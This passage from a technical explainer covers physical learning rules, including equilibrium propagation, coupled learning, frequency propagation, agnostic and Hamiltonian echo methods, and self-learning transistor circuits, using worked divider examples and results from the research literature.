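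As β grows without limit, equilibrium propagation becomes Movellan's rule, except that it still divides by β. In the divider, holding the output at 0.8 gives slope differences of −0.105 for *g₁* and +0.195 for *g₂*. These are the exact gradient of the energy with the output held at the target minus the energy in the free state. They are not the gradient of the loss, since *g₂* shrinks almost twice as fast as *g₁* grows. But the energy difference, which is 0.09 here, falls to zero when the free output reaches 0.8, so the rule still trains the circuit to produce the right output.

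Problems arise when the energy has several valleys. The bead described earlier had a shallow valley near 0.95 and a deeper one near −1.05. If it settles freely in the shallow valley and the target lies in the deeper one, the difference between the held and free energies is about −0.20. Learning is supposed to reduce this difference to zero, but it is already negative even though the answer is wrong. Movellan observed that learning usually deteriorates in such cases. A weak enough push avoids this because it leaves the state in the valley where it settled.

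Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung showed in 2003 that contrastive Hebbian learning can match backpropagation in a layered network, even with the outputs held fully at their targets. Their result requires backward connections that are tiny compared with the forward ones. Because the returning signal weakens at every layer, the learning rates must grow exponentially with distance from the output. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* mentions that the methods also agree in networks with linear outputs and in networks with no hidden neurons. Equilibrium propagation needs neither tiny feedback nor special learning rates, though its weights must be symmetric.

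Kerjan and colleagues trace the weak push to work by Hinton and James McClelland in the late 1980s and by Randall O'Reilly in 1996. Scellier and Bengio added a free choice of loss and a proof that, for any energy function, the weak-push limit gives the gradient of that loss.

A second precursor is recurrent backpropagation, which Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda published independently in 1987. Their networks also settle to a fixed state, and their method computes the same gradient. In the second phase, however, a separate network computes the errors step by step, using a linearised copy of the first network. A brain or circuit would have to contain this extra network and switch to a different kind of computation after each answer.

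In the *Equivalence* paper, Scellier and Bengio proved that the side network is unnecessary. During the nudged phase, the speed at which each neuron's state changes, divided by β, equals minus the error that the side network would hold at that moment. In the divider, if the junction has a capacitance of 1, the output first moves at a speed of 0.3β, and the output error is −0.3. Both then shrink together as the circuit settles. Stopping early gives a partial gradient. After one unit of time, the estimate for *g₁* is about −0.065, compared with its final value of −0.075.

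According to some accounts, Richard Feynman's undergraduate thesis, which led to a 1939 paper on forces in molecules, contains a cryptic form of recurrent backpropagation. Feynman showed that when a parameter of a molecule changes, such as the position of a nucleus, the slope of its energy depends only on the explicit change, and the rearrangement of the electrons contributes nothing. The clearest link is that the proof above used the same reasoning to remove the shift in the state from the slope of F. The thesis was about molecules rather than learning, so it contains only a tool that the method uses.

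### Coupled learning

Coupled learning, the method that Stern and colleagues tested with noisy pipes, also compares a free state with a slightly altered one. Equilibrium propagation applies a force, such as a small current, and lets the output settle. In coupled learning, a supervisor reads the free output and then holds it a small fraction η of the way to the target. For the divider with η = 0.1, the supervisor holds the output at 0.53. Each conductance then changes according to the difference between its two slopes, divided by η.

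This gives −0.1455 for *g₁* and +0.1545 for *g₂*, and the values approach −0.15 and +0.15 as η shrinks. These limits are exactly twice the true gradient because the divider's total conductance is 2. Changing the output by a fixed amount takes more current in a circuit that conducts better, so coupled learning in effect multiplies the error by the output's stiffness, the current needed per unit change in output. McGinnis and colleagues show that this multiplier is a single positive number for any circuit with one output. Coupled learning therefore follows the same path as gradient descent at a different speed, and the loss must fall whenever the conductances move.

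With several outputs, the direction can change as well. Two separate dividers, one with conductances of 1 and 1 and the other with 10 and 10, both have a target of 0.8. The gradient entries are ±0.075 for the first and ±0.0075 for the second, because the same change in conductance alters the ratio less when the conductances are large. Coupled learning gives ±0.15 for both. Each divider's output still moves toward its target, but the combined step is not in the direction of steepest descent. In a connected network, the errors at different outputs also mix.

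Stern and colleagues state that their method, coupled learning, does not converge to gradient descent as η shrinks. In simulated flow networks of 512 nodes, they treated each set of conductance changes as an arrow and compared its direction with that of the gradient. For η below about 0.1 the two directions were nearly identical, though they agreed slightly less as the number of outputs rose. At η near 1, which is close to contrastive Hebbian learning, the directions differed substantially. In networks of springs that learned by changing their rest lengths, the directions also agreed less as training neared a solution, but training still succeeded.

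They explain the agreement by deriving an approximate "effective cost", which depends on both the error and the stiffness of the network and is zero exactly when every output is right. Kerjan and colleagues make a stronger claim, that in general the updates from holding outputs do not follow the gradient of any function, even in the limit of a tiny displacement. Both can be true, because a rule can reach the same solutions as gradient descent without following a gradient to get there.

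The approximation often works well enough in practice. Stern and colleagues trained simulated flow networks of up to 2,048 nodes, and the error fell by orders of magnitude. One network, trained on 100 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones, classified 95% of new images correctly, compared with 98% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They also point out that the aging foam of the previous section follows the same rule with the free state left out. Without the free state, nothing cancelled the slopes once the free output was correct, so the divider with its output held at 0.8 ran past the answer.

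In *Energy-Based Learning Algorithms for Analog Computing* (2023), Scellier, Ernoult and colleagues trained convolutional Hopfield networks, which are built for images, with seven variants of contrastive learning, equilibrium propagation and coupled learning. All seven did about equally well on MNIST, but the gaps between them widened as the images became harder to classify. Kerjan and colleagues later compared pushing with holding in predictive coding networks, which also have an energy. The two performed similarly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, but pushing did significantly better on a reduced version of the much larger ImageNet collection.

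### A quantity that learning leaves unchanged

McGinnis and colleagues proved in 2026 that when equilibrium propagation or coupled learning trains all the conductances of a linear resistor circuit, the sum of the squares of the conductances stays constant throughout training. The proof assumes that the push is vanishingly small and that the conductances change continuously rather than in discrete steps.

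Under equilibrium propagation, the conductances stay at a constant distance from the origin. Scaling them all together does not affect the outputs, so the loss is the same along any straight line out from the origin. The gradient therefore has no component along that line, and learning always moves the conductances at right angles to it.

Coupled learning needs a different argument because it does not follow the gradient exactly. The conserved quantity's rate of change equals the rate at which the circuit's energy changes as the supervisor displaces the output. The free state minimizes that energy, so this rate is zero at the start of the displacement.

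The divider starts with conductances of 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 2. They must finish in the ratio 4 to 1 with the same sum of squares, which makes them about 1.372 and 0.343. Both methods arrive at these values. Descending the energy instead drained the conductances until the circuit stopped conducting. When the sum of squares is fixed, the conductances cannot all fall to zero, and none can grow without limit.

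If the parameters are resistances rather than conductances, the sum of their squares stays constant. More generally, a conserved quantity exists when each parameter only scales the current through its own component. The proof fails if some components do not learn, if the input is a fixed current rather than a fixed voltage, or if a parameter changes the shape of a component's response, as it can in a diode.

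McGinnis and colleagues used the law to prove that learning succeeds in certain circuits. In a circuit with one input, one output and a ground, either method reaches any target between the input voltage and zero unless at least one conductance shrinks to zero along the way. In a crossbar, where each input connects directly to each output through a resistor, the loss falls to zero exponentially fast for any single example with targets between the lowest and highest input voltages, even if some conductances do shrink to zero. A crossbar can also reproduce the relation between input and output voltages of any other linear resistor circuit, though training is not guaranteed to find every such relation.

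A finite push breaks the conservation law if the pushed state is compared with the free state. Pushing towards the target makes the conserved quantity shrink, and pushing away makes it grow. This matters little when there is one achievable target, because the drift stops when the error reaches zero. If there are many examples and no setting of the circuit fits them all exactly, some error always remains and the drift continues. In a simulated crossbar with five inputs, three outputs and 50 such examples, training with a push towards the target eventually shrank every conductance to zero. In a random circuit trained on 40 examples, resistors disappeared until no path connected the inputs to the outputs. The ratios between conductances may be nearly right before this happens, so stopping training early can preserve the solution.

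Comparing equal displacements in opposite directions removes the drift. In linear circuits, the drift cancels exactly for displacements of any size in coupled learning, and also in equilibrium propagation if the push is a fixed current set by the free error. In nonlinear circuits, McGinnis and colleagues expect conservation to be only approximate, and they leave open whether that is enough to keep the conductances away from zero.

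## Conditions the physics must meet

The proof that a small push reveals the gradient assumes that the system has an energy function and settles to a minimum of it. Training a system this way also requires a means of storing the free state, pushing with the right strength, waiting for the system to settle and then changing the parameters. Each one excludes some systems, but researchers have found ways around several of these requirements.

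### Influence in both directions

A system is reciprocal when any two of its parts influence each other equally strongly. For example, a spring pulls equally hard on both its ends, and a resistor conducts equally well in both directions. Any system that follows the steepest descent of an energy function is reciprocal. Feedforward networks and chemical synapses are not, because they carry signals only one way.

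The two-weight network from the backpropagation example shows what goes wrong. Suppose its two neurons settle instead of being calculated in turn, with the hidden activity *h* relaxing towards *w₁x* and the output *o* towards *w₂h*:

d*h*/d*t* = *w₁x* − *h*

d*o*/d*t* = *w₂h* − *o*

With *x* = 2, *w₁* = 1.5 and *w₂* = 4, the network comes to rest at *h* = 3 and *o* = 12, the same values as before, but no energy function can produce these equations. If one did, the right-hand sides would be its downhill slopes in *h* and in *o*. For any smooth function, the slope in *h* changes with *o* at the same rate as the slope in *o* changes with *h*. Here the first rate is 0, because *o* does not appear in the equation for *h*, and the second is 4.

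Pushing the output towards its target of 7 with β = 0.01 lowers it by 0.0495, but the hidden neuron stays at 3 because no connection runs back to it. The natural estimate of the gradient for each weight is the sending neuron's activity times the fall in the receiving neuron's activity, divided by β. For *w₂* this gives 3 × 4.95 = 14.85, close to the true 15. For *w₁* it gives 0, but the true value is 40. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in simulated feedforward networks, where the uncorrected rule trains only the last layer. The error grows as the one-way part of the influences grows relative to the mutual part. In the extreme case, where every influence has an equal and opposite partner and nothing else acts, the rule gives the exact negative of the gradient, so training raises the loss.

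Their correction changes the physics during the push. Once the network has settled, they calculate how much the influence between each pair of neurons differs in the two directions. They then add a force that reverses this difference for any movement away from the free state. In the two-neuron network, this force cancels the effect of *h* on *o* and creates an effect of *o* on *h* with a strength of 4. The output again falls by 0.0495, but the hidden neuron falls by four times as much, 0.198. The estimates become 14.85 and 39.6, and approach 15 and 40 as the push weakens.

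The correction requires a backward connection whose strength equals *w₂*, which brings back weight transport. Scurria and colleagues call the correction spatially local because it acts only between connected neurons, but they grant that a physical device would need both the forward and the feedback connections, even if the feedback is off while the network produces its output. Their second version, dyadic equilibrium propagation, gives every variable two copies, whose average represents the activity and whose difference represents the error. This doubled system has an energy function, but it settles at a saddle point, where the energy is lowest in some directions and highest in others. In simulations on images, the first version learned faster and more accurately than ordinary equilibrium propagation, even in networks that began with symmetric weights.

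The mathematics does not require exact symmetry, however. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz et al., 2026) shows that a nonlinear system has to be reciprocal only for small disturbances around the state it reaches. It also shows that influences may differ in the two directions if a known, fixed transformation, such as a rescaling or a mirror reflection, turns the system into its own reverse.

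The two-neuron network happens to qualify. Feeding the output error of 5 into the hidden neuron instead of the output neuron shifts the hidden activity by 5 and the output by 4 × 5 = 20. Reading these shifts in reverse order gives 20 for the hidden neuron and 5 for the output, the same errors that backpropagation calculated. With a third neuron in the chain, this would work only if the two successive connections were equally strong, and training would have to keep them equal.

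Kendall uses a different near-symmetry. In the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a standard simplification of a neuron, one variable excites and the other inhibits, so their effects on each other have opposite signs. Kendall calls such systems skew-gradient and shows that equilibrium propagation still works in them. A deep network of these neurons learned MNIST about as well as a standard energy-based model. But his circuit diagram for a chain of these neurons connects them with resistors, which are reciprocal. His extension therefore relaxes the symmetry condition within each neuron but doesn't solve the problem of one-way synapses between neurons.

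### Holding two states at once

Equilibrium propagation subtracts the free state from the nudged state, but the free state is gone by the time the network reaches the nudged one. Experimenters have solved this with external memory or with two identical copies of the network. A third solution is to represent the activity and the error at the same time, using two quantities that are distinguishable at each component.

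In *Frequency Propagation*, Anisetti, Kandala and colleagues (2024) keep the input steady and make the push oscillate. For the divider with equal conductances, a target of 0.8 and a push of strength 0.1 × sin(ω*t*), the output swings about 0.015 to either side of 0.5. The first resistor has a steady voltage drop of 0.5 and an oscillating drop of −0.015, where the minus sign means that the drop shrinks as the push grows. The second resistor has drops of 0.5 and +0.015. Multiplying each resistor's two drops and dividing by 0.1 gives the gradient, −0.075 and +0.075. The steady part is the activity and the oscillating part is the error signal. Because the push alternates between towards and away from the target, the leading errors in the gradient estimate cancel, as they do when an experimenter pushes in both directions.

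A component needs information about when each cycle starts. Without it, the component can't distinguish +0.015 from −0.015, because delaying a sine wave by half a cycle turns it upside down. Anisetti and colleagues suggest a waveform that no delay can turn upside down, such as the absolute value of a sine, which has sharp corners at the bottom and smooth humps at the top. They trained a simulated linear network of 40 nodes to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. The theorem does not cover the variant in which a supervisor holds the output at an oscillating value, although that variant may be easier to build.

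The brain might also work this way. Recordings suggest that the cortex carries signals forward at 30 to 80 cycles per second and feedback at about 5 to 18. Separate channels would meet the memory condition, but the recordings do not show that the feedback carries an error.

*Learning by non-interfering feedback chemical signaling in physical networks* (Anisetti, Scellier and Schwarz, 2022) uses a dissolved chemical as the second quantity. Water pressure in a network of pipes carries the activity. A supervisor then releases the chemical at the outputs in proportion to the error and lets it spread until its concentration is steady. Each pipe's conductance changes by the product of the pressure drop and the concentration drop along it. The method was inspired by slime mould, a single-celled organism that signals where food is with a chemical that softens its tubes.

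The proof relies on reciprocity, because the chemical has to spread backwards through the pipes exactly as pressure spreads forwards. It also assumes that the chemical diffuses too fast for the flow to sweep it along. Anisetti and colleagues could not say whether learning still follows the gradient in the more realistic case where the flow does carry the chemical.

### The size of the push

In a nonlinear system, a strong push biases the gradient estimate, while noise can hide the effect of a weak one. Linear systems avoid this trade-off because their response is exactly proportional to the push. Bösch and colleagues point out that the error signal in these systems can therefore be as strong as the experimenter likes.

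A finite push biases the gradient, but Scellier and colleagues show that the result is the exact gradient of a slightly different loss, the average loss as the push grows from zero to β. In the divider, the true loss is 0.045. A push of β = 0.5 towards the target gives an average of 0.036, because the push helps the output, and an equal push away from it gives 0.060. Comparing a push of 0.25 towards the target with a push of 0.25 away gives 0.0457. All these measures are zero when the output is right, so the biased loss still has its minimum at the correct output if the circuit can produce it. When no setting fits every example, the minimum can be somewhere else.

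Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke removed the bias for a push of any strength by making the push oscillate through complex numbers. But Anisetti and colleagues note that it is unclear how a network of resistors or springs could have complex-valued states.

### Settling before learning

If the conductances change while the voltages are still moving, the comparison mixes the effect of the push with the effect of learning. The voltages therefore have to settle much faster than the conductances change, and the input has to stay constant in the meantime.

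In frequency propagation, the circuit must settle much faster than the push oscillates, and the push must complete at least one cycle before the parameters change. The divider with a junction capacitance of 1 has a settling time of 0.5. If the push takes 31 units of time per cycle, the estimated gradient is about 1% too small. If it takes 3.1 units, the voltage lags behind and the estimate is half the true value. In a larger network the lag varies from place to place, which also changes the direction of the update. A lag of more than a quarter of a cycle reverses the sign of that component of the update. Anisetti and colleagues expect the settling time to grow in proportion to the size of the network, but note that the time for a digital network's forward and backward passes also grows with its size.

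Equilibrium propagation can train a quantum system by comparing its ground state, the state of lowest energy, with and without a push. Each update needs only two ground states, however many parameters there are. But a quantum system does not reliably settle into its ground state by itself, and in the worst case finding it is probably infeasible even for a quantum computer. Training could require repeating this task thousands of times.

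*Equilibrium propagation in non-equilibrium quantum systems* (Gandotra, Noachtar and Clerk, 2026) studies systems that are driven by an outside source, constantly lose energy to their surroundings, and settle into a steady state on their own. This state does not minimise an energy, so the usual proof of equilibrium propagation fails, but Gandotra and colleagues show that the method needs only one consequence of having an energy. If a small change in control A changes reading B at a certain rate, then a small change in control B must change reading A at the same rate. They proved that this holds exactly in two families of driven systems, a lattice of interacting quantum magnets and a lattice of interacting particles, because of a hidden time-reversal symmetry. They demonstrated training on simple examples and left open how complex a task such systems could learn.

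### Parameters that move by themselves

Equilibrium propagation produces a number for each parameter, and a separate device then has to make the change. Agnostic equilibrium propagation, the method of Scellier and colleagues, leaves the change to the physics. Its parameters float, which means that they move downhill in energy as the state does. Left alone, floating parameters drift away from the right answer, like the divider's conductances when they slid towards zero. Each parameter θ therefore gets a control knob *u*, tied to it by a stiff spring with energy (*u* − θ)²/2ε, where a small ε means a stiff spring. The whole system settles to a minimum of

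(*u* − θ)²/2ε + E + βC

Training on one example takes four steps.

1. The operator reads the current value of every parameter.
2. The operator presents the input without a push. While the state settles, the operator turns the knobs so that the parameters stay at the values just read.
3. The operator locks the knobs and turns on the push.
4. The state and the parameters settle together, and the operator reads the new parameter values.

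In step 2 the input pulls on each parameter, and the operator stretches the spring until it balances that pull. The stretch, *u* − θ, then equals ε times the slope of the energy in the free state. When the push changes the slope, the spring still offsets the free slope, so the parameter moves in response to the difference between the two slopes until the forces balance again.

Suppose the divider's conductances could float, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. Both free slopes are 0.125, so the operator holds the conductances at 1 by setting both knobs to 1.0125. After the push, *g₁* settles at 1.00072 and *g₂* at 0.99926. These changes raise the output without a push from 0.5 to about 0.5004.

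Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for small ε and β, the new parameters are

θ_new = θ_old − εβ × gradient

plus terms that shrink faster than εβ. The product εβ is thus the step size, here 0.01, and the theorem predicts changes of +0.00075 and −0.00075. Nobody needs a formula for E, which is why the method is called agnostic. The operator does have to know the loss, in order to apply the push.

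Theorem 2 states that, for pushes and springs of any strength, an update cannot raise the previous section's averaged loss on the current example. In step 2 the old parameters minimise the spring energy plus the settled energy without the push. In step 4 the new parameters minimise the spring energy plus the settled energy with the push. Each set of parameters therefore gives a total no higher than the other would under the same conditions. Adding the two inequalities cancels the spring energy and shows that the push adds no more energy at the new parameters than at the old ones. That added energy divided by β is the averaged loss, so the loss cannot rise. Ordinary gradient descent has no such guarantee, and too large a step raised the loss in the two-weight network. An update can still make the system worse on other examples.

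In a simulated curve-fitting task with ε and β both at 0.5, ordinary gradient descent became unstable, but the basic form of the agnostic method did not. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer misclassified 2.36% of new images when trained with a push towards the target and 1.29% when trained with pushes in both directions. The curve-fitting simulation included a simple controller that adjusted the knobs, but for MNIST the researchers saved time by calculating the right knob settings directly, so the MNIST tests provide little evidence about the controllers. They also don't show how well ordinary gradient descent would have done, because its runs were numerically unstable and mostly failed to learn.

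For every example, the operator still has to set the inputs, read the outputs, apply the push, and lock and release the knobs. Each parameter also needs its own feedback controller, which must remember the old value while it holds the parameter there. The method therefore stores one target value per parameter instead of the free state. A simple controller that raises the knob whenever the parameter is too low is enough, and Scellier and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine training parameters without some means of monitoring and controlling them.

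More basically, the method can train only some parameters. Anisetti and colleagues object that it can't train the conductances of ordinary resistors or the stiffnesses of ordinary springs, because these do not change to minimise the system's energy. The method needs components whose adjustable property responds to the energy, and the paper proposes no particular device. The spring between knob and parameter can have an energy that isn't quadratic, but this changes the metric, the rule for measuring distance between parameter settings, and so changes which direction is steepest.

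### Learning from a material's own changes

Many materials change under stress, as the aging foam did, and a learning system might use those changes as its updates. Anisetti, Kandala and Schwarz (2023) write in *Emergent learning in physical systems as feedback-based aging in a glassy landscape* that they know of no physical process that updates the weights as the learning rules require, but they hypothesize that repeated feedback could do so. An input force acts on the material, and a feedback force proportional to the error acts on its outputs. The feedback force disappears only when the output is correct, so a material that slowly yields to stress might settle into a state that produces the correct output.

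Simulations tested whether learning resembles aging. A network of 40 nodes and 390 connections learned a linear transformation of ten inputs into ten outputs, and its error fell almost to zero along a curve like that of a relaxing glass. The network also became softer, and many connections shrank to their minimum. With only 78 connections it learned poorly, and with random targets it did not soften. These results show that gradient learning looks like aging, but they don't show whether any aging material follows the gradient, because the simulation imposed the gradient rule on every connection.

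*Harnessing intuitive local evolution rules for physical learning* (Ezraty, Stern and Rubinstein, 2025) starts from a rule for how the material changes. In the simplest case, a tube's resistance changes at a rate proportional to the pressure drop across it, as it might if pressure clogged or cleared the tube. A supervisor controls only the pressures at the inputs and outputs. It measures the outputs while the resistances stay fixed, then works out how each resistance should change. Finally, it calculates the input and output pressures that come closest to producing those changes and applies them.

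The updates can't match the gradient exactly, because a network with four inputs, three outputs and a ground has fifteen tubes and the supervisor sets only seven pressures. They still pointed mostly down the gradient, and the simulated network classified over 93% of new irises correctly after training on 30 flowers. On larger tasks, a material whose resistance responded to the cube of the pressure drop learned better than one with a proportional response. Ezraty and colleagues suggest that the cube concentrates the changes in the few tubes that matter most. The material does its own updating, but the supervisor needs a computer to find the pressures, and the resistances must somehow stay fixed during measurement. The networks had no hidden layers, so the method has not been tested on the harder part of credit assignment.

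### Systems that never settle

A frictionless bead on a spring never stops moving, so there is no resting state to compare. Hamiltonian echo backpropagation, which Víctor López-Pastor and Florian Marquardt developed for such systems, relies on the fact that frictionless motion can run backwards. It reverses every velocity at the end of a run, and the system retraces its path. Adding a small push that depends on the error during the reversal makes the return path slightly different, and that difference carries the error to every part of the system.

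A bead of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1 is released at *x* = 1. After a quarter of a swing, 1.57 units of time, it passes *x* = 0 at a speed of 1. If its target at that moment was *x* = −0.2, the error is 0.2. Reversing the bead's velocity would bring it back to 1. Reversing the velocity and also reducing the speed by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 would bring it back only to 0.98. At each moment of the return, the second path's position minus the first's is divided by 0.1, then multiplied by the bead's position at the matching moment of the outward swing. Integrating these products over the return gives −0.157, the rate at which the loss changes with the spring's stiffness. The rate is negative because a stiffer spring would have carried the bead past zero, closer to its target.

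In López-Pastor and Marquardt's full scheme, the parameters are also moving parts of the system, and the same dynamics update them without an external calculation of the gradient. However, Anisetti and colleagues note that the method needs a practical way to time-reverse the signal. Friction rules out an exact reversal. Syrup, for example, slows a bead on the way out and again on the way back, so the bead cannot retrace its path.

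### The common principle

Bösch and colleagues derive several methods, including equilibrium propagation, its quantum version and Hamiltonian echo backpropagation, from the adjoint method, an older technique that engineers use to optimise systems that obey known equations. The adjoint method introduces a second set of values, the adjoint field, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small extra force at each place and moment. To find the gradient for a parameter, one multiplies the adjoint field by the force that a small change in that parameter would add, and sums over the run. Backpropagation's errors, such as the error of 20 at the hidden neuron in the two-weight network, play the same role as the adjoint field.

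Every system has an adjoint field, but the field generally obeys different equations from the system. In the adjoint equations, influences run in the opposite direction, and if the system's state changes over time, the equations follow the original motion backwards. A computer can solve them separately. A physical system can produce its own gradient if the same hardware also obeys the adjoint equations when given only new inputs and starting conditions. Bösch and colleagues worked out sufficient conditions for this.

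| System | Sufficient condition | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, settled or moving | Reciprocity; friction is allowed | Same device with the error as its input, at any strength |
| Nonlinear, settled | Stable resting state, reciprocal for small disturbances | Weak push, compared with the free state |
| Nonlinear, moving, without friction | Reversible motion, reciprocal for small disturbances | Reversed motion with a weak push |
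| Nonlinear, moving, with friction | None found for unaided hardware | Exact method blocked |

The last row covers most everyday nonlinear systems whose answer is a movement and not a resting state. For such a system to retrace its original path, friction would have to add energy instead of removing it. But the small difference that carries the error must still decay as if friction were present, and one device can't do both. An experimenter who knows the friction exactly can get around this by applying a calculated force to every part it affects, but that requires precise control throughout the system. Approximate rules are still possible.

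This framework weakens some earlier objections. The hardware needs the right symmetry where it operates, but it doesn't need an energy function. An experimenter must know the form of the equations and where each parameter enters them, but often doesn't need to know the parameters' values. If each parameter multiplies a force, as a conductance does, the measured motions are enough to calculate the gradient, and slow drift in the device does not spoil it. The framework only covers how to calculate the gradient, and Bösch and colleagues assume that an external teacher then changes the parameters.

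## Circuits that have learned without a processor, and how far the method scales

Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania have built circuits in which each component changes its own conductance. No computer calculates a gradient or determines whether a component should raise or lower its conductance. But the largest circuit has only 32 trainable components, and larger networks of this kind exist only in simulation.

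### Two copies of one circuit

Coupled learning compares a free state with a held one, and a circuit can't be in both at once. Dillavou, Stern and colleagues (*Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, 2021) therefore built two copies of the same network of 16 adjustable resistors. Both copies receive the inputs, and the supervisor holds the outputs of one copy partway to the target. At every resistor, a small circuit compares the voltage drops in the two copies. If the drop is larger in the held copy, the resistor and its twin both move up one of 128 resistance settings. Otherwise they both move down one.

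This network learned to deliver 3 volts at three outputs when its inputs were at 5, 1 and 0 volts, and its squared error fell more than ten-thousandfold. It also learned to produce two different weighted sums of two inputs at once, with a more than hundredfold fall in error. It then learned seven tasks in a row, with different input and output nodes and without resetting the resistors. It could also learn again after extreme damage, because every surviving resistor keeps adjusting itself.

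A network of ordinary resistors can produce only weighted sums of its inputs. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, therefore replaced the resistors with 32 transistors that meet at 16 nodes. A transistor's conductance depends on the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, which a capacitor stores. It also depends on the voltages at the transistor's two ends, and this makes the network nonlinear. Twin transistors share a capacitor, so their gate voltages always match. During learning, electronics beside each pair change the gate voltage at a rate proportional to

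(free voltage drop)² − (held voltage drop)²

When the push shrinks a transistor's voltage drop, the transistor becomes more conductive, as coupled learning requires. The network's voltages settle in about a microsecond, while learning takes about 18 milliseconds to change the gate voltages substantially.

The transistor circuit learned XOR in about five seconds of training. In this task, the output must take one value when exactly one of two inputs is high and another value otherwise. No linear circuit can do this, because raising one input of a linear circuit has the same effect whatever the other input is. In another task, the circuit fitted a curve to eight points in about four seconds. It corrected the average output first, then the slope, then the curvature, and it followed much the same order in 29 similar tasks. Ordinary neural networks also learn simple patterns before complicated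 ones.

The supervisor had to move the output at least a fifth of the way to the target to get consistent results, because the signal from a very small push was too weak for the electronics. It moved the output halfway for XOR and all the way for the curves. With pushes this strong, coupled learning's updates can point well away from the gradient, as simulations had already found. The circuit is therefore good evidence that a network can learn from a local comparison of two states, but weaker evidence that it descends the gradient.

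Once trained, the circuit uses 10 to 20 trillionths of a joule per transistor to produce an output, or less than a billionth of a joule in total. Training uses far more energy because the update electronics draw about 0.1 watts for each trainable connection. Ten seconds of XOR training uses about 32 joules, as much as producing 50 to 100 billion outputs. The group can switch these electronics off after training, but the capacitors hold their voltages poorly over time. A computer still supplies the examples and targets and turns learning on and off.

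### Bias, drift and a remedy

The transistor circuit always retained some error, however long it trained. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, found the reason by switching the circuit back and forth between two tasks. It kept moving around a loop of settings, whereas a perfect circuit would find a setting that solves both tasks and stay there. The real circuit moved away from such a setting even when it started there, and the longer it trained on one task, the worse it became at the other. The loops were smooth and repeatable, which ruled out random noise as the cause.

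The cause was a small, constant bias in the update electronics of each component. In the divider with a target of 0.8, every setting on the line *g₁* = 4*g₂* gives zero error. If a bias pushes the conductances off this line, an error appears and learning pushes them back. Movement along the line produces no error to correct, so even a tiny bias can make the conductances drift until a component reaches the limit of its range. A new task has a different line, so the drifted setting is wrong for it. The group tested this account on a circuit with two adjustable transistors and one fixed connection. The errors they predicted from the measured biases agreed well with the observed ones, but the predicted shapes of the loops were less accurate. They liken the process to representational drift, in which the brain activity that accompanies a stable memory or skill gradually changes.

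Their remedy, overclamping, keeps the learning signal large by always moving the output by the same amount, for example 0.05 volts, and making the learning time, rather than the push, proportional to the error. With an error of 0.01 volts, a halfway push would move the output by only 0.005 volts, which the bias can swamp. A push ten times as large for a tenth of the time changes the conductances by about the same amount, but gives the bias only a tenth of the time to act. A related problem appeared in the resistor networks of *How to Train Your Resistive Network*, where training with free and held states was less stable than a method that replaces the held state with a separate probe signal, although both reached comparable accuracy.

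Overclamping also let the group look for double descent, an effect familiar from large neural networks. A network's error on new examples rises as its number of parameters approaches the number of training examples, then falls again once the parameters far outnumber the examples. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) used the same 32-transistor circuit and varied the number of training points from 1 to 64, with 7% of the labels deliberately wrong. The loss on new points peaked at about five training points and dropped sharply with fewer. Without overclamping there was no peak, because the circuit could not fit the training points precisely enough.

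This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The share of new points that the circuit misclassified had no such peak and rose as the training data shrank. The circuit's results resembled those of digital networks with only seven or eight trainable parameters. Conductances cannot be negative and have a limited range, so 32 transistors are equivalent to far fewer ordinary weights.

### A classification that needed no network

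The first Pennsylvania circuit also sorted iris flowers by species. After training on 30 flowers, it classified more than 95% of 120 others correctly, compared with 98% for logistic regression. But the species had to be worked out from the three output voltages in a separate step, which averaged the outputs for each species and assigned each flower to the species with the nearest average.

Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra (2026), in *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, applied that last step to the raw flower measurements without a network, and it classified 97% correctly. Adding the best linear network they could find gave 96%. In their simulations, training appeared to succeed even when the updates went up the gradient instead of down. The iris score is therefore very weak evidence that the circuit learned, and the same doubt applies to iris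 results from other linear networks. On points arranged in two concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, the linear network and the averaging step scored only 61%. An ordinary neural network scored 99%, and guessing would score 50%.

The objection does not affect the XOR result, which used no averaging step. But Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra argue that nonlinearity alone is not enough, because classification also requires a network to amplify some signals and suppress others. A passive circuit's output cannot exceed its inputs, and the circuit generally cannot subtract one input from another. The transistor circuit avoids the second limit by using the difference between two nodes as its output, but it still has no amplifier. In the XOR task the inputs differed by 0.45 volts and the target outputs by only 0.087 volts. Each stage of a deeper passive circuit would have to work with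 the signal left by the stage before it.

### Simulations of larger circuits

In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated the Pennsylvania design using the manufacturer's transistor model and trained three circuits of increasing size.

| Task | Transistors | Result on new data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort radar signals into two classes | 147 | 97.2% correct | 87.5% for logistic regression |
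| Recognise small images of digits | 1,247 | 98.06% correct | About 96% for linear classifiers |
| Write short scientific sentences, word by word | 13,664 | Up to 100% grammatical | None |

With realistic noise and mismatched components, the first two scores fell to 95.3% and 96.9%. At the setting where every sentence was grammatical, 57% did not appear in the training text.

The circuits grew much larger but not deeper. In the two larger ones, every transistor connects an input directly to an output. The inputs are held at fixed voltages, so the outputs cannot influence one another, and each transistor only has to correct the output it is attached to. These circuits have no hidden nodes, so they avoid the hard part of credit assignment. The radar circuit has five hidden nodes, but the gate voltages of the transistors leading into them changed by only 5 millivolts on average, compared with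 238 to 867 millivolts for the other groups. The sentence-writing circuit also received its words as numbers derived from SciBERT, a language model trained with backpropagation. Pandey and colleagues did not train an equivalent network with backpropagation for comparison.

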